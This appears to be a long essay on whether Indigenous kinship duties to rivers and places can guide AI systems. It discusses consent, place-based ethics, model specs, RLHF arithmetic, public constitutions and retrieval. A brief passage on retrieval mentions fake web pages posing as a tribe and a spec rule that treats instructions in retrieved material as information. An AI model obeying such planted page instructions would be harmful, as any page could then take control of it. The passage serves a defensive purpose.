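*Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (Paul, 2025) draws on Indigenous ideas of kinship in a list of 17 principles for technology, including AI. Sanjana Paul, of MIT and Rooted Futures Lab, describes humans, other beings and technologies as joined in "networks of kinship and mutual responsibility". She cites Deloria and Lewis et al., among others, for this idea, so Todd's complaint doesn't apply. She also warns against treating Indigenous knowledge as a resource to extract, or consulting people only after decisions are made.

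The principles came out of "dialogue with communities, technologists, and scholars", but it's unclear from that phrase which communities took part or whether any could have refused. This matters because two of the principles conflict with what some Indigenous peoples want. One requires just technology to be open-source, with all information about its creation freely available, and Te Hiku has refused those terms for its recordings. Another is that technology should enable "all people to access all parts of the Earth", but people place a rāhui on a bay, or tapu on a burial ground, to keep others out.

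Paul presumably had private beaches and corporate secrecy in mind, and she supports self-determination, so she might well allow exceptions. But somebody who applied the principles as written would override the rules of the people whose ideas they invoke. A concept can unintentionally lose its practice this way, as when kinship is kept as a general feeling of connection but its rules about staying away are dropped.

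Paul does better on land than many writers on technology ethics, because she calls for repatriation and for restoring places that technology has damaged. But her model, the 1991 Principles of Environmental Justice, also has a principle about Native peoples' treaties with the US government, and her list does not.

Indigenous authorship matters a great deal, but it doesn't settle everything. Arista, Pechawis and Kite each wrote about their own people's thought, and Pechawis named his Cree adviser and included his dinner guests' objections. Objections are easy to leave out of a set of principles, but readers need them to judge how much support an idea has. Indigenous people can also separate ideas from the practices they belong to, as Abdilla's team concluded from its own experiment with marriage rules, though it would be unreasonable to call that theft.

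Suppose instead that a large AI company instructs its model to "honour Indigenous wisdom about our kinship with all life". The company has taken nothing secret. But it hasn't named a specific people, so nobody in particular can correct it, and the instruction doesn't specify any action. It does make the company look good. If the company's data centre also draws water from a river that a tribe is trying to recover, the tribe will probably care much more about the water than about the instruction. Coulthard's criticism fits this case closely, because the company gives up nothing by offering this recognition.

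### What critics ask for

Critics most often ask for free, prior and informed consent, a standard that appears throughout the UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Consent is free if nobody has pressured people into it, prior if they give it before the decision, and informed if they understand what will happen and what could go wrong. They must also be able to refuse, using their own procedures. Under the Declaration, this standard applies to projects on Indigenous land, and states should provide redress for cultural, intellectual and spiritual property taken without consent. The Declaration isn't binding and is addressed mainly to states, so a company's reasons to follow it are mostly moral.

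"Free" is the hardest condition of consent to satisfy. Tūhoe's negotiators understood personhood well enough when they accepted it, but the Crown had ruled out the option they preferred. One of Coombes's interviewees described agreeing to anything on offer before another elder died. A community that deals with an AI company may be in a similar position if it expects the company to describe the community's traditions even without its help.

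The other conditions deal with what happens before and after people agree:

- **Named sources.** A developer should credit particular peoples and teachers, not "Indigenous wisdom". Anne Poelina, one of the co-authors of *Stop Burying the Lede*, is a Nyikina traditional custodian of the Fitzroy River in Western Australia. In another article that year, she and her co-authors listed the river itself as first author.
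- **Community authority.** People should be able to correct how others use their knowledge, not merely comment on it. Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, presents an opinion piece, written with Gio Lugo Miole, that calls for "meaningful authority" over how AI systems use Indigenous data, languages and knowledge.
- **Shared benefit.** The San agreement on Hoodia is an example, though royalties are worth little if the product never sells, and the hoped-for diet drug never reached the market.
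- **The right to refuse.** This includes refusing later, so developers have to warn people at the start how hard it is to remove something from a trained model.

A developer who accepts all of this still has to find out whom to ask. At Te Urewera, asking Tūhoe alone would leave out Ngāti Kahungunu, and asking only the official body of either would leave out its dissenters. Small organisations also can't answer every company that writes to them. These are reasons to ask for something specific and to pay for people's time. If a company can't find anyone with the authority to agree, it can still describe the published debate and say who holds which view, but it shouldn't announce that its system follows that people's values.

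### If ideas belong to nobody

Someone might reply that this treats ideas as if they were land. If a programmer in Toronto comes to think of a river as a relative, the people of the Whanganui still have their river as an ancestor. Copyright protects the words of a book but not its ideas, and people use Aristotle's ideas without asking Greeks for permission. Deloria and Kimmerer presumably published their books so that strangers would read them. Avoiding Indigenous thought for fear of complaints would also be unjust, because developers would then draw the values of AI systems only from already dominant traditions.

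This view is right about published arguments. Anyone may use them, with credit, and may also criticise them, since exempting Indigenous philosophers from criticism would be condescending. The view is also right about exclusion, and Todd would agree. She complained that scholars left Indigenous thinkers out of a discussion of ideas those thinkers had held first.

But the other complaints don't depend on anyone owning ideas. If an elder shares a ceremonial song or the location of a burial ground on condition that it goes no further, passing it on breaks a confidence, as sharing a medical record would. Saying that a product follows tikanga implies that other people approve of it. A drug company may quote a doctor's textbook, but it can't say that she endorses its pills unless she does. Whether ideas are free for anyone to use also has no bearing on who should own a riverbed.

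The comparison with Aristotle also leaves out some history. From 1885 to 1951 Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving on the Northwest Coast, and jailed people for holding it. Institutions in a country that punished people for practising reciprocity have more reason than most to give credit and share benefits when they use the idea.

Outsiders can also change what an idea means to the people it came from. New Zealand's Parliament risked doing this in 1991, when it put its own definition of kaitiakitanga into law. A chatbot that gives millions of people the same short definition could have a similar effect, especially on young people who use it to learn about their own traditions.

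A developer can reasonably read Kimmerer's essay on harvesting plants and train a model to raise the question of whether to take something before the question of how much, but should say where the idea came from. Calling the result "Potawatomi values" would need the agreement of Potawatomi people other than Kimmerer.

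## Can duties tied to one place guide an AI used everywhere?

A kinship duty belongs to particular people in a particular place, while a general-purpose AI model answers questions from people everywhere, about any river. The same model might help a hapū on the Whanganui write an objection to a power scheme and then help the power company reply to it. Several Indigenous thinkers also believe that such duties come from the place as well as applying there. If they are right, a developer can't simply take a duty tied to one river and build it into a model for use on all rivers.

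### Why place is supposed to matter

In *God Is Red* (1973), Vine Deloria Jr. contrasted religions organised around time with religions organised around space. Christianity centres on a history that runs from creation to salvation, so missionaries can carry it anywhere. Native American religions draw their meaning from specific places and what happened there. Deloria wrote that American Indians hold their lands "as having the highest possible meaning" (quoted in Wildcat 2005, *Indigenizing the Future*). His formula for this was "power and place produce personality", according to Cultural Survival. His son Philip Deloria told Rabe that the argument implies no tradition will be effective or meaningful outside its own place (*Reviewer Kristen Rabe Interviews Philip Deloria, Son of Vine Deloria Jr*). Christianity would then owe its success in the Americas to empires.

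Many American Christians would disagree, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim. Deloria is more convincing about duties. *Sacred Lands and Religious Freedom* (Deloria, 1991) discusses a 1988 US Supreme Court case about a six-mile logging road through mountains in northern California where three tribes held ceremonies. The court ruled that religious freedom did not stop the government from using its own land as it liked. Justice O'Connor reasoned that almost any government activity will offend somebody's search for spiritual fulfilment. Deloria answered that she had mistaken a duty for a preference. In his account, higher powers had commanded people to perform certain ceremonies at certain places for the sake of the earth and all forms of life, and people can't fulfil that command anywhere else.

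Deloria's contrast has limits. *Deloria's God is Red and Liberationist Philosophies of Black Religion* (Blog of the APA, 2023) notes that John Mbiti's account of African religions emphasises a different sense of time rather than place. It adds that *God Is Red* doesn't directly address the many Native nations that the United States removed from the places where their religions began.

In *Indigenous place-thought & agency amongst humans and non-humans*, Vanessa Watts (2013), who is Anishinaabe and Haudenosaunee, makes the stronger claim that land is alive and thinks, and that people and other beings get their ability to act from its thoughts. She calls this "place-thought". In the Haudenosaunee account, Sky Woman fell through a hole in the sky, birds lowered her onto a turtle's back, and the land grew from her body and the turtle's. Watts insists that these events happened and are not a story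 with a moral. Agreements between people and animals then shaped the clans, which is why peoples without access to the sea have no whale clans. She objects when outsiders reduce these histories to "words, principles, morals", because humans then keep control over who counts as able to think and act.

Glen Coulthard's term "grounded normativity" means the practices and long experience on the land that shape how a people treats others, human or not. Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, a Michi Saagiig Nishnaabeg writer quoted in the Blog of the APA's *In Reciprocity We Fill Our Spirits as Well as Our Bellies* (2023), says that land is "both context and process". For example, someone might learn what a fair share is by dividing a catch with relatives every year rather than by reading a rule about fairness. In *Grounded Normativity / Place-Based Solidarity* (2016), Coulthard and Simpson add that this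 relationship with land teaches a people how to deal respectfully with other nations that share responsibility for a territory. An ethic rooted in one place can therefore guide dealings with strangers, but through diplomacy rather than a principle that strangers apply by themselves.

These arguments count heavily against an AI that claims to have learned a people's ethics from text, but less against one that only recognises that other people have duties. A visitor can know that a family is in mourning, and behave accordingly, without learning to mourn as they do.

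### Four ways to answer an engineer

An engineer at an electricity company asks a general-purpose model to plan a diversion from a tributary of the Whanganui. Later she asks it to plan one from a river in another country, where no law mentions kinship with the river and the model has no record of anyone claiming such kinship. A developer could prepare the model for both requests in at least four ways.

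The simplest approach is to extract a general principle, such as reciprocity, and apply it everywhere. Deloria came close to this. He called the Indian philosophy of land use "so utterly simple that it seems stupid to repeat it": people must live with other forms of life on the land and not destroy it. A model that followed this principle would suggest taking less water, building passes for eels and restoring wetlands in return, whichever river the engineer asked about. For the river with no known relatives, this is probably the best of the four, because it doesn't depend on anyone coming forward.

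On the Whanganui it leaves out too much. The iwi consider the existing diversion of the headwaters contrary to their tikanga, and eel passes don't address that objection. The model would also decide what the river should get in return without asking anyone. Even reciprocity works differently in different places. In *Culture in the Code*, an article on what AI developers could learn from anthropology, Schmer-Galunder (2026) cites Marcel Mauss's analysis of gifts, in which people must wait before giving something back because an immediate return would turn the gift into a transaction. A compensation package that settled everything on the day the water started flowing might offend people for that reason.

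Schmer-Galunder also describes how Google gave its Gemini image generator a hidden instruction to depict diverse people. The system applied it to every request, including those for historical scenes, and produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Current models are much better at adapting a principle to its context, but they can't adapt it to a relationship they know nothing about.

A developer could write an indexical rule, which is a single rule whose requirements depend on where it is applied. "Drive on the side that local law requires", for example, puts drivers on the left in Auckland and on the right in Quito. The rule for kinship would be to honour the duties that apply here, as stated by the people who have them. "Here" has to mean the place that a project would affect. If it meant the user's location, an engineer could avoid that place's duties by asking from Singapore.

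For the Whanganui, the model could explain the river's four statutory values, tell her which decisions belong to the council and which to Te Pou Tupua, and advise her to talk to the hapū beside the tributary before choosing a route.

However, it isn't clear what "honour" requires. If the model only has to inform the engineer, the rule is about as weak as the "particular regard" that failed to protect Ihumātao. If the model must refuse to help with anything the river's people oppose, an AI company would be trying to enforce a veto that New Zealand's Parliament chose not to grant. It seems better for the model to compare the options, including leaving the water where it is, to report accurately what the river's people have said, and to refuse to help hide the project from them.

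The indexical rule gives no answer for the other river, and the model cannot distinguish a river that never had relatives from one whose relatives were driven away by a government. Deloria describes how US officials banned many ceremonies on reservations, and some tribes kept holding them on public holidays and told curious whites they were honouring George Washington. People who had to hide a relationship in this way will have left little evidence of it in a model's training data.

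The model should therefore treat the lack of a record as missing information. It should ask the engineer which people live or used to live along the river, and fall back on a general duty not to wreck rivers.

Alternatively, each community could have its own model. Schmer-Galunder wants affected communities to have "interpretive sovereignty", meaning authority over how others interpret their values, and having their own models would give them much of that authority. If the Whanganui hapū trained and tested a model, as Te Hiku Media did for speech recognition, they could leave out whatever they wanted to keep private and have it refuse to plan diversions. But the engineer would still use the assistant her company pays for, and the model wouldn't help the other river or peoples who can't afford to build their own. This approach suits a community that wants a tool for its own members, but it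 won't influence outsiders unless general models query the community's model.

The most modest approach is to keep the AI out of the relationship. The model would do the hydrology, decline to say what anyone owes the Whanganui, and refer the engineer to Te Pou Tupua and the iwi's settlement body. This fits the arguments about place better than the other approaches, because nobody has to turn a relationship into text for a company to use. But a model that designs the tunnel has still helped to build it, even if it also refers the engineer to others. Small offices would also have to handle all the referrals. For the other river, the model might have nobody to suggest except the regulator and the peoples who live nearby.

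The indexical rule seems the best basis for a general-purpose model, provided that, for most details, the model refers people to those with authority, and that it has a general principle for rivers that nobody speaks for. The rule won't be much use, even then, if the model raises the subject only after finishing the plan.

### How far family duties are a guide

A general rule can cover very particular obligations, as it does with family duties. A woman's duty to care for her mother is agent-relative, but the rule that people should look after their parents applies to everyone. Strangers can also respect the duty without knowing exactly what it involves. A hospital in Toronto can consult the family of a patient from Lagos without first working out what Yoruba children owe their mothers. Under the indexical rule, an AI should treat a river's relatives in much the same way.

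The comparison is weaker in other respects. Nearly everyone agrees that mothers have moral standing, but the engineer may believe that only sentient beings do, which would exclude rivers. Governments record births and marriages and often have rules about which relative decides for a patient, but very few rivers have an official representative. Duties to parents also seem to vary less between cultures than duties to rivers or plants.

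In another passage that Wildcat quotes, Deloria says that followers of the world religions debate the question "Who is my neighbor?", whereas tribal peoples "know precisely who their relatives are" and what they owe them. For a general-purpose model, the question of whom it has duties to will always be open.

Watts would probably add that the duty doesn't come from the general rule. The same is true in families, where a daughter who visited her mother only because a rule required it would seem to have misunderstood something. But the hospital can let a daughter in without sharing her reasons for visiting. Likewise, an AI can follow a rule about other people's kinship, as long as its developer doesn't present the rule as a summary of what kinship is.

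### When the people concerned disagree or keep silent

The rule is least helpful when two peoples make conflicting claims to one river. Suppose a people upstream says that an old agreement lets them divert water in dry years, and a people downstream says the agreement has lapsed. The model can avoid anything that both peoples forbid. Where they disagree, it should describe both claims and say that it can't settle the dispute. Coulthard and Simpson's emphasis on diplomacy suggests that it should also look for treaties or customs by which the two peoples have shared the river. Even a careful summary may favour whichever people has published more in English, so the model should tell the engineer if its information is lopsided.

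Disagreement within a community raises a similar problem. Deloria wrote that the sacredness of land doesn't cause disputes among Indians, because even those who don't believe in it respect the tradition. The Navajo and Hopi disputes over coal, and the two Mescalero votes on nuclear waste, suggest he was too optimistic. If an elected council approves a diversion and a group of elders opposes it, the model should report the council's decision, how the council reached it and what the elders object to, without judging which side is more authentic.

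Some people hold duties that they can't explain to outsiders. Deloria writes that certain ceremonies are for the health of the "other peoples" of creation, such as birds, animals and plants, and that discussing the details would violate those relationships. US courts have nevertheless asked tribes to show that a site is central to their religion, which may require them to reveal what they are supposed to keep secret. A model could accept being told "not there" without demanding a reason. It should also refuse to work out the location of a secret site from old maps and anthropologists' notes, which current models could probably do quite well.

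One objection is that anyone could invent a secret site to block a neighbour's road. Justice O'Connor worried that sacred claims might determine the use of all public land. Justice Brennan suggested in dissent that traditional practitioners should have to show why some sites matter more than others, and Deloria thought this was not unreasonable. A court needs a test like that because its ruling can stop a road, but a model that only tells an engineer to speak to someone can accept a claim on less evidence.

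Deloria also expected people to receive revelations at new places. He complained that courts would protect a religion that "shows every symptom of being dead" but restrict one that seemed alive. A developer would make the same mistake by giving a model a fixed list of sacred rivers or by relying only on training data, which stops at a certain date.

Many people also live far from the places they have duties to. The American Indian Movement began among Native people in cities, and its activism in the early 1970s forms the background to *God Is Red*. Deloria wrote that Indians who have never visited certain sacred sites still feel that the sites are an essential part of their being. A model that used location to determine who has which duties would overlook a Whanganui descendant's kinship with the river if that person lived in Sydney, and would attribute the same kinship to a tourist in Whanganui.

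If the woman in Sydney asks what she owes the river, the model can take her word about her ancestry, tell her what is public and suggest that she talk to her relatives or the iwi's settlement body. She may also have duties where she lives now. Wildcat encourages people in general to re-examine and adopt cultures that emerged from the places where they choose to live. In Sydney, though, that would mean learning from the Aboriginal people whose Country it is, on their terms.

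### Could an AI have a kinship duty of its own?

An AI model has earlier versions but no ancestors who lived in a particular place, so it can't inherit a kinship duty to that place. It doesn't have a home either, because copies of it run in many data centres at once and a company can move them. Lewis and colleagues quote the anthropologist Genevieve Bell's question, "if AI has a country, then where is that country?" They answer that it currently belongs to a country that excludes most of the world's ways of knowing. This criticises who builds AI, but it doesn't identify a place to which a model could have duties.

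Shared place is the most promising basis for such a duty. On John Miller's account, another being is your kin if you depend on it to exist, and a model may depend on river water to cool the data centre where it runs. But this would connect the model to the river beside the data centre, not to the Whanganui, and only until the company moved the model elsewhere.

Reciprocity requires giving something, as the Lakota ceremony for making relatives does, but a model owns nothing to give. Schmer-Galunder compares chatbots that say "I love you" to the bamboo control towers that Melanesian islanders built after the Second World War in the hope that cargo planes would return. The towers had the right form but couldn't bring the planes. She would presumably say the same of a chatbot that called a river its grandmother. Her argument assumes that a chatbot has no mind, which people dispute, but the conclusion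 doesn't depend on that assumption, because a model with a mind could still have no history with the Whanganui.

Watts thinks that everything has spirit and therefore agency, so her view makes it hard to rule out an AI in principle. A hapū might adopt a particular system under its own protocols and keep it for decades, and the system might gradually acquire duties to the hapū's river. This wouldn't work for a general-purpose model that every community adopted. That model would be related to the people upstream, the people downstream and the engineer's family, and a person in that position would normally try to mediate or stay out of the dispute.

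For now, an AI can respect other people's kinship duties but probably can't have its own. The company that runs it, by contrast, takes water from particular rivers and buys metals from particular mines, often for years, and it has money and land it can use to give something back. If anyone involved in making AI owes a river something like a kinship duty, it is more likely to be the company than the model.

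## By what routes could such duties enter an AI system's values?

An AI company could train its model to take account of people who have a kinship duty to the Whanganui River, though it probably can't give the model such a duty. It could do this through the principles it writes, the people it pays to judge answers, the public it consults, or the sources the model looks up to answer a question, but part of the duty can be lost on each route.

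### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for its Claude models to read. The company calls it the final authority on what it wants Claude to be, though some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

The January 2026 text mentions the natural world in a passage about humility. Anthropic wants Claude to act "with respect for what it inherits and cannot replace", including in nature, and not to casually break or override such things. When a request might do harm, the considerations Claude should weigh include the welfare of any non-human beings whose interests matter morally, along with human relationships, communities and traditions. A river could count as irreplaceable, but it has welfare only if it has interests, and a sentientist would deny that it does.

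Anthropic also asks Claude to be a presence that people of many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. It wants Claude to help people on their own terms, be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and honour existing boundaries, institutions and forms of life. A model that followed this guidance might well tell the engineer planning a diversion about the hapū beside the tributary. But Anthropic doesn't mention that particular people may owe something to a particular place, or tell Claude to find out who they are.

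OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values that now organise it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care involves considering the situation of everyone affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and producing dependable work. None of the five definitions in that summary mentions nature, non-human beings or tradition. The closest is a new default that models should follow relevant social norms. The river's people and the engineering profession both have norms about diversions, and the definition doesn't specify which are relevant.

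In an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the stated purpose included ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that this was the company's goal and that it didn't want models to pursue it autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to let a model pursue the good of a river on its own initiative.

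In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same fault would be serious in guidance about kinship with nature, which is needed when people disagree about, for example, whether to leave a river alone.

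### Adding a principle

A written principle can affect much of a model's training without people rating answers on each topic it covers, such as rivers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it in light of a principle and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices supply the reward for further training.

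A developer could write a principle such as "If a project would affect a river or other place, consider whether particular people have duties to it, and raise this before planning the work." This would be easy to add. But the model that applies the principle has learned about Indigenous peoples from the same mixture of sources as everyone else, including the film script attributed to Chief Seattle. It might reward a reverent-sounding answer when an engineer needed the name of an office to call. Worked examples would help, especially ones in which the people with duties to a river disagree or the answer is unwelcome.

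Anthropic prefers broad principles to specific rules because models have to deal with situations that nobody foresaw. It accepts that rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps a few for especially high-stakes behaviour. A kinship duty combines a broad principle, such as respect for a bay, with specific rules, such as a ban on taking shellfish there until the people who closed the bay reopen it. A developer can write the principle into a constitution, but couldn't list every closure or keep the list up to date.

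The developer also has to decide how binding the principle is. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models direct how their applications behave, within boundaries it sets. If respect for kinship duties were an ordinary default, an electricity company could override it by telling its assistant to address only hydrology. If it were a boundary, the company could not remove it, but OpenAI would be enforcing a principle that many governments don't enforce.

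### Ratings by human judges

Developers also train models on human preferences. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, which scores answers so as to predict those choices. Suppose answer A to the engineer is an efficient tunnel design, and answer B first asks whether she has spoken to the river's people. Of the raters, 99 per cent choose A with probability 0.8. The other 1 per cent have a kinship duty to the river and choose A with probability 0.05. The pooled rate is

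0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.7925

In the usual kind of reward model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of the choice:

score(A) − score(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For the majority alone, *p* is 0.8 and the gap is 1.39. Including the minority reduces the gap to 1.34. A reward model fitted only to the minority's choices would have a gap of −2.94, a strong preference for B, but in the pool their near-unanimous objection barely changes the gap. The two answers would tie only if the minority made up 40 per cent of the raters.

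Further training can then exaggerate the gap. A common method divides the gap in scores by a constant and adds the result to the model's log-odds of giving A. The constant limits how far the model moves from where it started. If it is 0.1 and the model was originally indifferent, a gap of 1.39 makes A about a million times as likely as B, and a gap of 1.34 makes it about 660,000 times as likely, so in either case the engineer is very unlikely to see B.

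These numbers are invented, but nothing in the calculation requires the majority to be hostile. They may simply never have heard of the hapū.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences record what people chose but not why. A rater who picks the option without a tunnel because the river is her ancestor contributes the same data as one who picks it because he dislikes tunnels. The paper also points out that developers need some idea of a value before they can ask about it. To find out whether someone has integrity, you have to know to ask about keeping promises under pressure. Likewise, developers can't learn what anyone owes a particular river from rating tasks that never mention it.

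A developer could choose whose judgments count instead of pooling everyone's. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual rater would judge an online comment, and let the people using it choose whose predicted verdicts should count. When practitioners assembled more diverse juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed. A developer could similarly let the predicted verdicts of a river's descendants decide answers about that river. This would prevent other raters from outvoting them, but it wouldn't establish their consent, because the model would only predict what they would say. Somebody would also still have to establish who the descendants are.

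### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried having the public write the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* they recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography. On Polis, an online platform, participants contributed 1,127 statements proposing rules for an AI chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers kept the statements that both groups supported.

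About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across the nine social categories of a standard test.

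A developer can train a model on principles chosen by the public without making it less useful, but a representative sample is a poor way to find kinship duties. If Native people were 2 per cent of the roughly 1,000 participants, there would have been about 20 of them. The United States has 575 federally recognised tribes, so at least 555 would have had no member taking part.

Another difficulty is that the selection rule favours common ground, so it will tend to leave out duties that most participants don't have. Polis measures consensus roughly by multiplying the share of each group that agrees, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72. "AI should respect people's duties to their rivers" might score well, since few people would bother to oppose it, but "The hapū should decide what the AI says about this river" probably would not. Participants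 split over whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, and the researchers left that statement out.

A company could instead run the exercise with the people of a single catchment. This would give much better guidance about their river, but no guidance about other rivers.

### Three forms of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could reflect a variety of values.

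An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. It might tell the engineer that some people regard the river as an ancestor, while others regard it as a source of power and irrigation. This is accurate and better than silence, but it presents a duty as one opinion among several and gives the descendants' refusal the same standing as an irrigator's preference.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. If 1 per cent of that population would raise the hapū's relationship with the river, the model would mention it to about one engineer in a hundred. That is useful for simulating a survey but makes no sense as a way to honour an obligation. Sorensen and colleagues found some evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching a population's distribution of answers.

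A steerable model can answer from a particular perspective when asked. This route suits kinship best because the answer can vary with the river and the people. However, an engineer asking about a river is unlikely to request the perspective of the local hapū (Māori kin group), so the developer would have to design the model to consider that perspective without being asked and give it the information to do so.

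Most of the research on this last point concerns nations or broad demographic groups, and direct tests of Indigenous values seem rare. Schmer-Galunder cites evidence that language models lean toward Western values and misrepresent people from elsewhere. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled its people's, with a correlation of −0.70. That model is long out of date, and repeating the study with a new one would still miss most Indigenous peoples, since national averages combine Māori answers, for example, with those of other New Zealanders.

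A more relevant study is *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson. They asked four models to answer as members of 16 demographic groups and compared the results with answers from 3,200 people. The models often sounded more like outsiders imagining a group than like its members, and their answers varied less than real people's. The study wasn't about Indigenous values, and newer models may do better. But if the same thing happens when a model speaks as a Navajo elder, users will probably get the stereotype of the ecological Indian and not learn that the Navajo council agreed to a coal mine.

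### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues think that neither preferences nor plain text represents values well. They call a document such as the Model Spec "values-as-text" because its writers don't commit to any account of what a value is or how values fit together. They argue that such text is open to capture by political slogans and needs constant patching when vague principles fail in new contexts. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

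One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which are structured to distinguish values from impulses and social pressure, represent shared norms and roles, and keep the reasons for a norm so that a system can apply it to new cases. A thick record of a rāhui might contain the rule (nobody takes shellfish from this bay), the reason (the bay's life force is weak), the authority (the people with mana there) and the end condition (those people lift it). From this record, a model could work out, far more easily than from "protect shellfish" alone, that the closure covers a new kind of dredge that nobody had mentioned and probably doesn't cover swimming.

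The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. As Schmer-Galunder explains, a camera would record the same eyelid movement for a twitch and a wink, so a thick description has to include what the movement means to the people involved. Similarly, leaving water in a river could be neglect, thrift or a duty to an ancestor.

One existing method comes close to such a model. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked what each person would pay attention to when making such a choice. Participants then judged whether one person's value was wiser than another's in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". About 89 per cent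 of participants felt well represented. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them experts.

This is encouraging for kinship values, because people who have looked after a river would have a chance to persuade others without outnumbering them. But they would still depend on strangers finding their values wise, and a hapū's authority over its river isn't supposed to depend on strangers' approval.

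Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They also aim to align AI and institutions with what people value, which doesn't fit some accounts of kinship. John Miller, for example, thinks people owe things to a river whether or not they value it. Schmer-Galunder's view that values emerge through social practice and can't simply be extracted raises a further doubt. Anthropologists get thick descriptions by living with people for one to three years, which she admits is impractical for AI developers. A structured record summarizes values better than a slogan does, but it won't contain what people learn by closing and reopening a bay.

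### Looking it up

A model that can search doesn't need to have memorised anyone's duties. When the engineer asks about the tributary, it could identify the places the diversion would affect, look up who speaks for them, read their current public statements and pass these on with contact details before it starts the plan. If the iwi changed its position, the model's next answer could change the same day, without retraining. Looking up each people's position suits the variety of Indigenous peoples better than applying a general principle does. Speakers at a November 2026 panel for investors, reported in Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*, said there can be as many approaches to AI as there are US tribes, of which there are 575.

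Looking things up can also fail. The hapū may have no website, or an outdated one, or may have decided not to publish what the model is looking for. Someone could also set up a fake page in a tribe's name saying that it welcomes the project. The model should therefore prefer sources that the people concerned have confirmed, and somebody has to keep a register of those sources.

The model's developer also decides how much authority a source has. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told models to treat instructions found in web pages and other retrieved material as information, not as commands. This is a sensible protection against fraud, since otherwise any web page could take control of a model. Under the same rule, a model can tell an engineer about a hapū's published refusal but doesn't have to obey it. The new Model Spec has a section on considering context carefully, but Newsroom America describes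 that context as evidence of people's intentions and preferences, such as earlier conversations. An engineer's earlier conversations will show what she wants from the river but very little about other people's duties to it.

### Models that a community governs

A community with its own model can write the principles, judge the answers and stop a release, as Te Hiku Media did with speech recognition. Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute uses the term "Tribal digital sovereignty" for how Indigenous nations govern their models, code, contracts and data centres as well as their data. One value in the institute's guidebook is "data as kin", which means that people ask how they care for their relatives and apply the answer to governing data.

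A tribe could start from Anthropic's constitution, which anyone may use for any purpose without asking permission. The tribe could rewrite the passages on nature and tradition and use the result to train a model whose weights are public. Training would cost more than preparing the document, because the tribe would need engineers, computing power and people to judge the model's answers.

A tribe's model will influence the engineer only if her own assistant consults it. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues built systems in which a large general model draws on smaller models trained on the perspectives of particular communities. For a kinship duty, it would also be important that the community run the smaller model and be able to change or withdraw it. The company would still control how its own model used the reply, unless a contract limited that control.

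This route seems to preserve more of a duty than the others do, because the people who hold the duty keep deciding what it requires. This route also requires the most effort from those people.

### Requirements for a whole project

All of these routes assume that the developer is going to build the model. According to Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026), Ray and Ray think Indigenous ecological knowledge gives a basis for asking whether the size of a proposed model is justified, given its environmental impact. Their paper, *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (2026), compares kaitiakitanga with hózhó, a Navajo idea of harmony and balance, and derives requirements for individual AI projects and for public policy. It recommends Indigenous representation in AI policymaking, culturally appropriate rules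 for data, and impact assessments led by communities.

The question about size is the most valuable part. A constitution can't settle it, because the company has already used the electricity and water by the time a model has learned the constitution's principles. Angie Abdilla's method and Suzanne Kite's protocol also place this question early in the process.

Ray and Ray also say that taking account of Indigenous knowledge prevents project failure and ensures that projects are viable in Indigenous settings. Their comparison of two ethical ideas, with examples from Māori environmental management and Navajo health projects, can't establish this. That would require comparing projects that took account of Indigenous knowledge with similar projects that didn't. Mongabay also describes Sebastián Lehuedé's work on resistance to a Google data centre in Chile, which never opened because of local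 protests. The case suggests that ignoring the people who live with a source of water can stop a project, but consulting them might have stopped it too.

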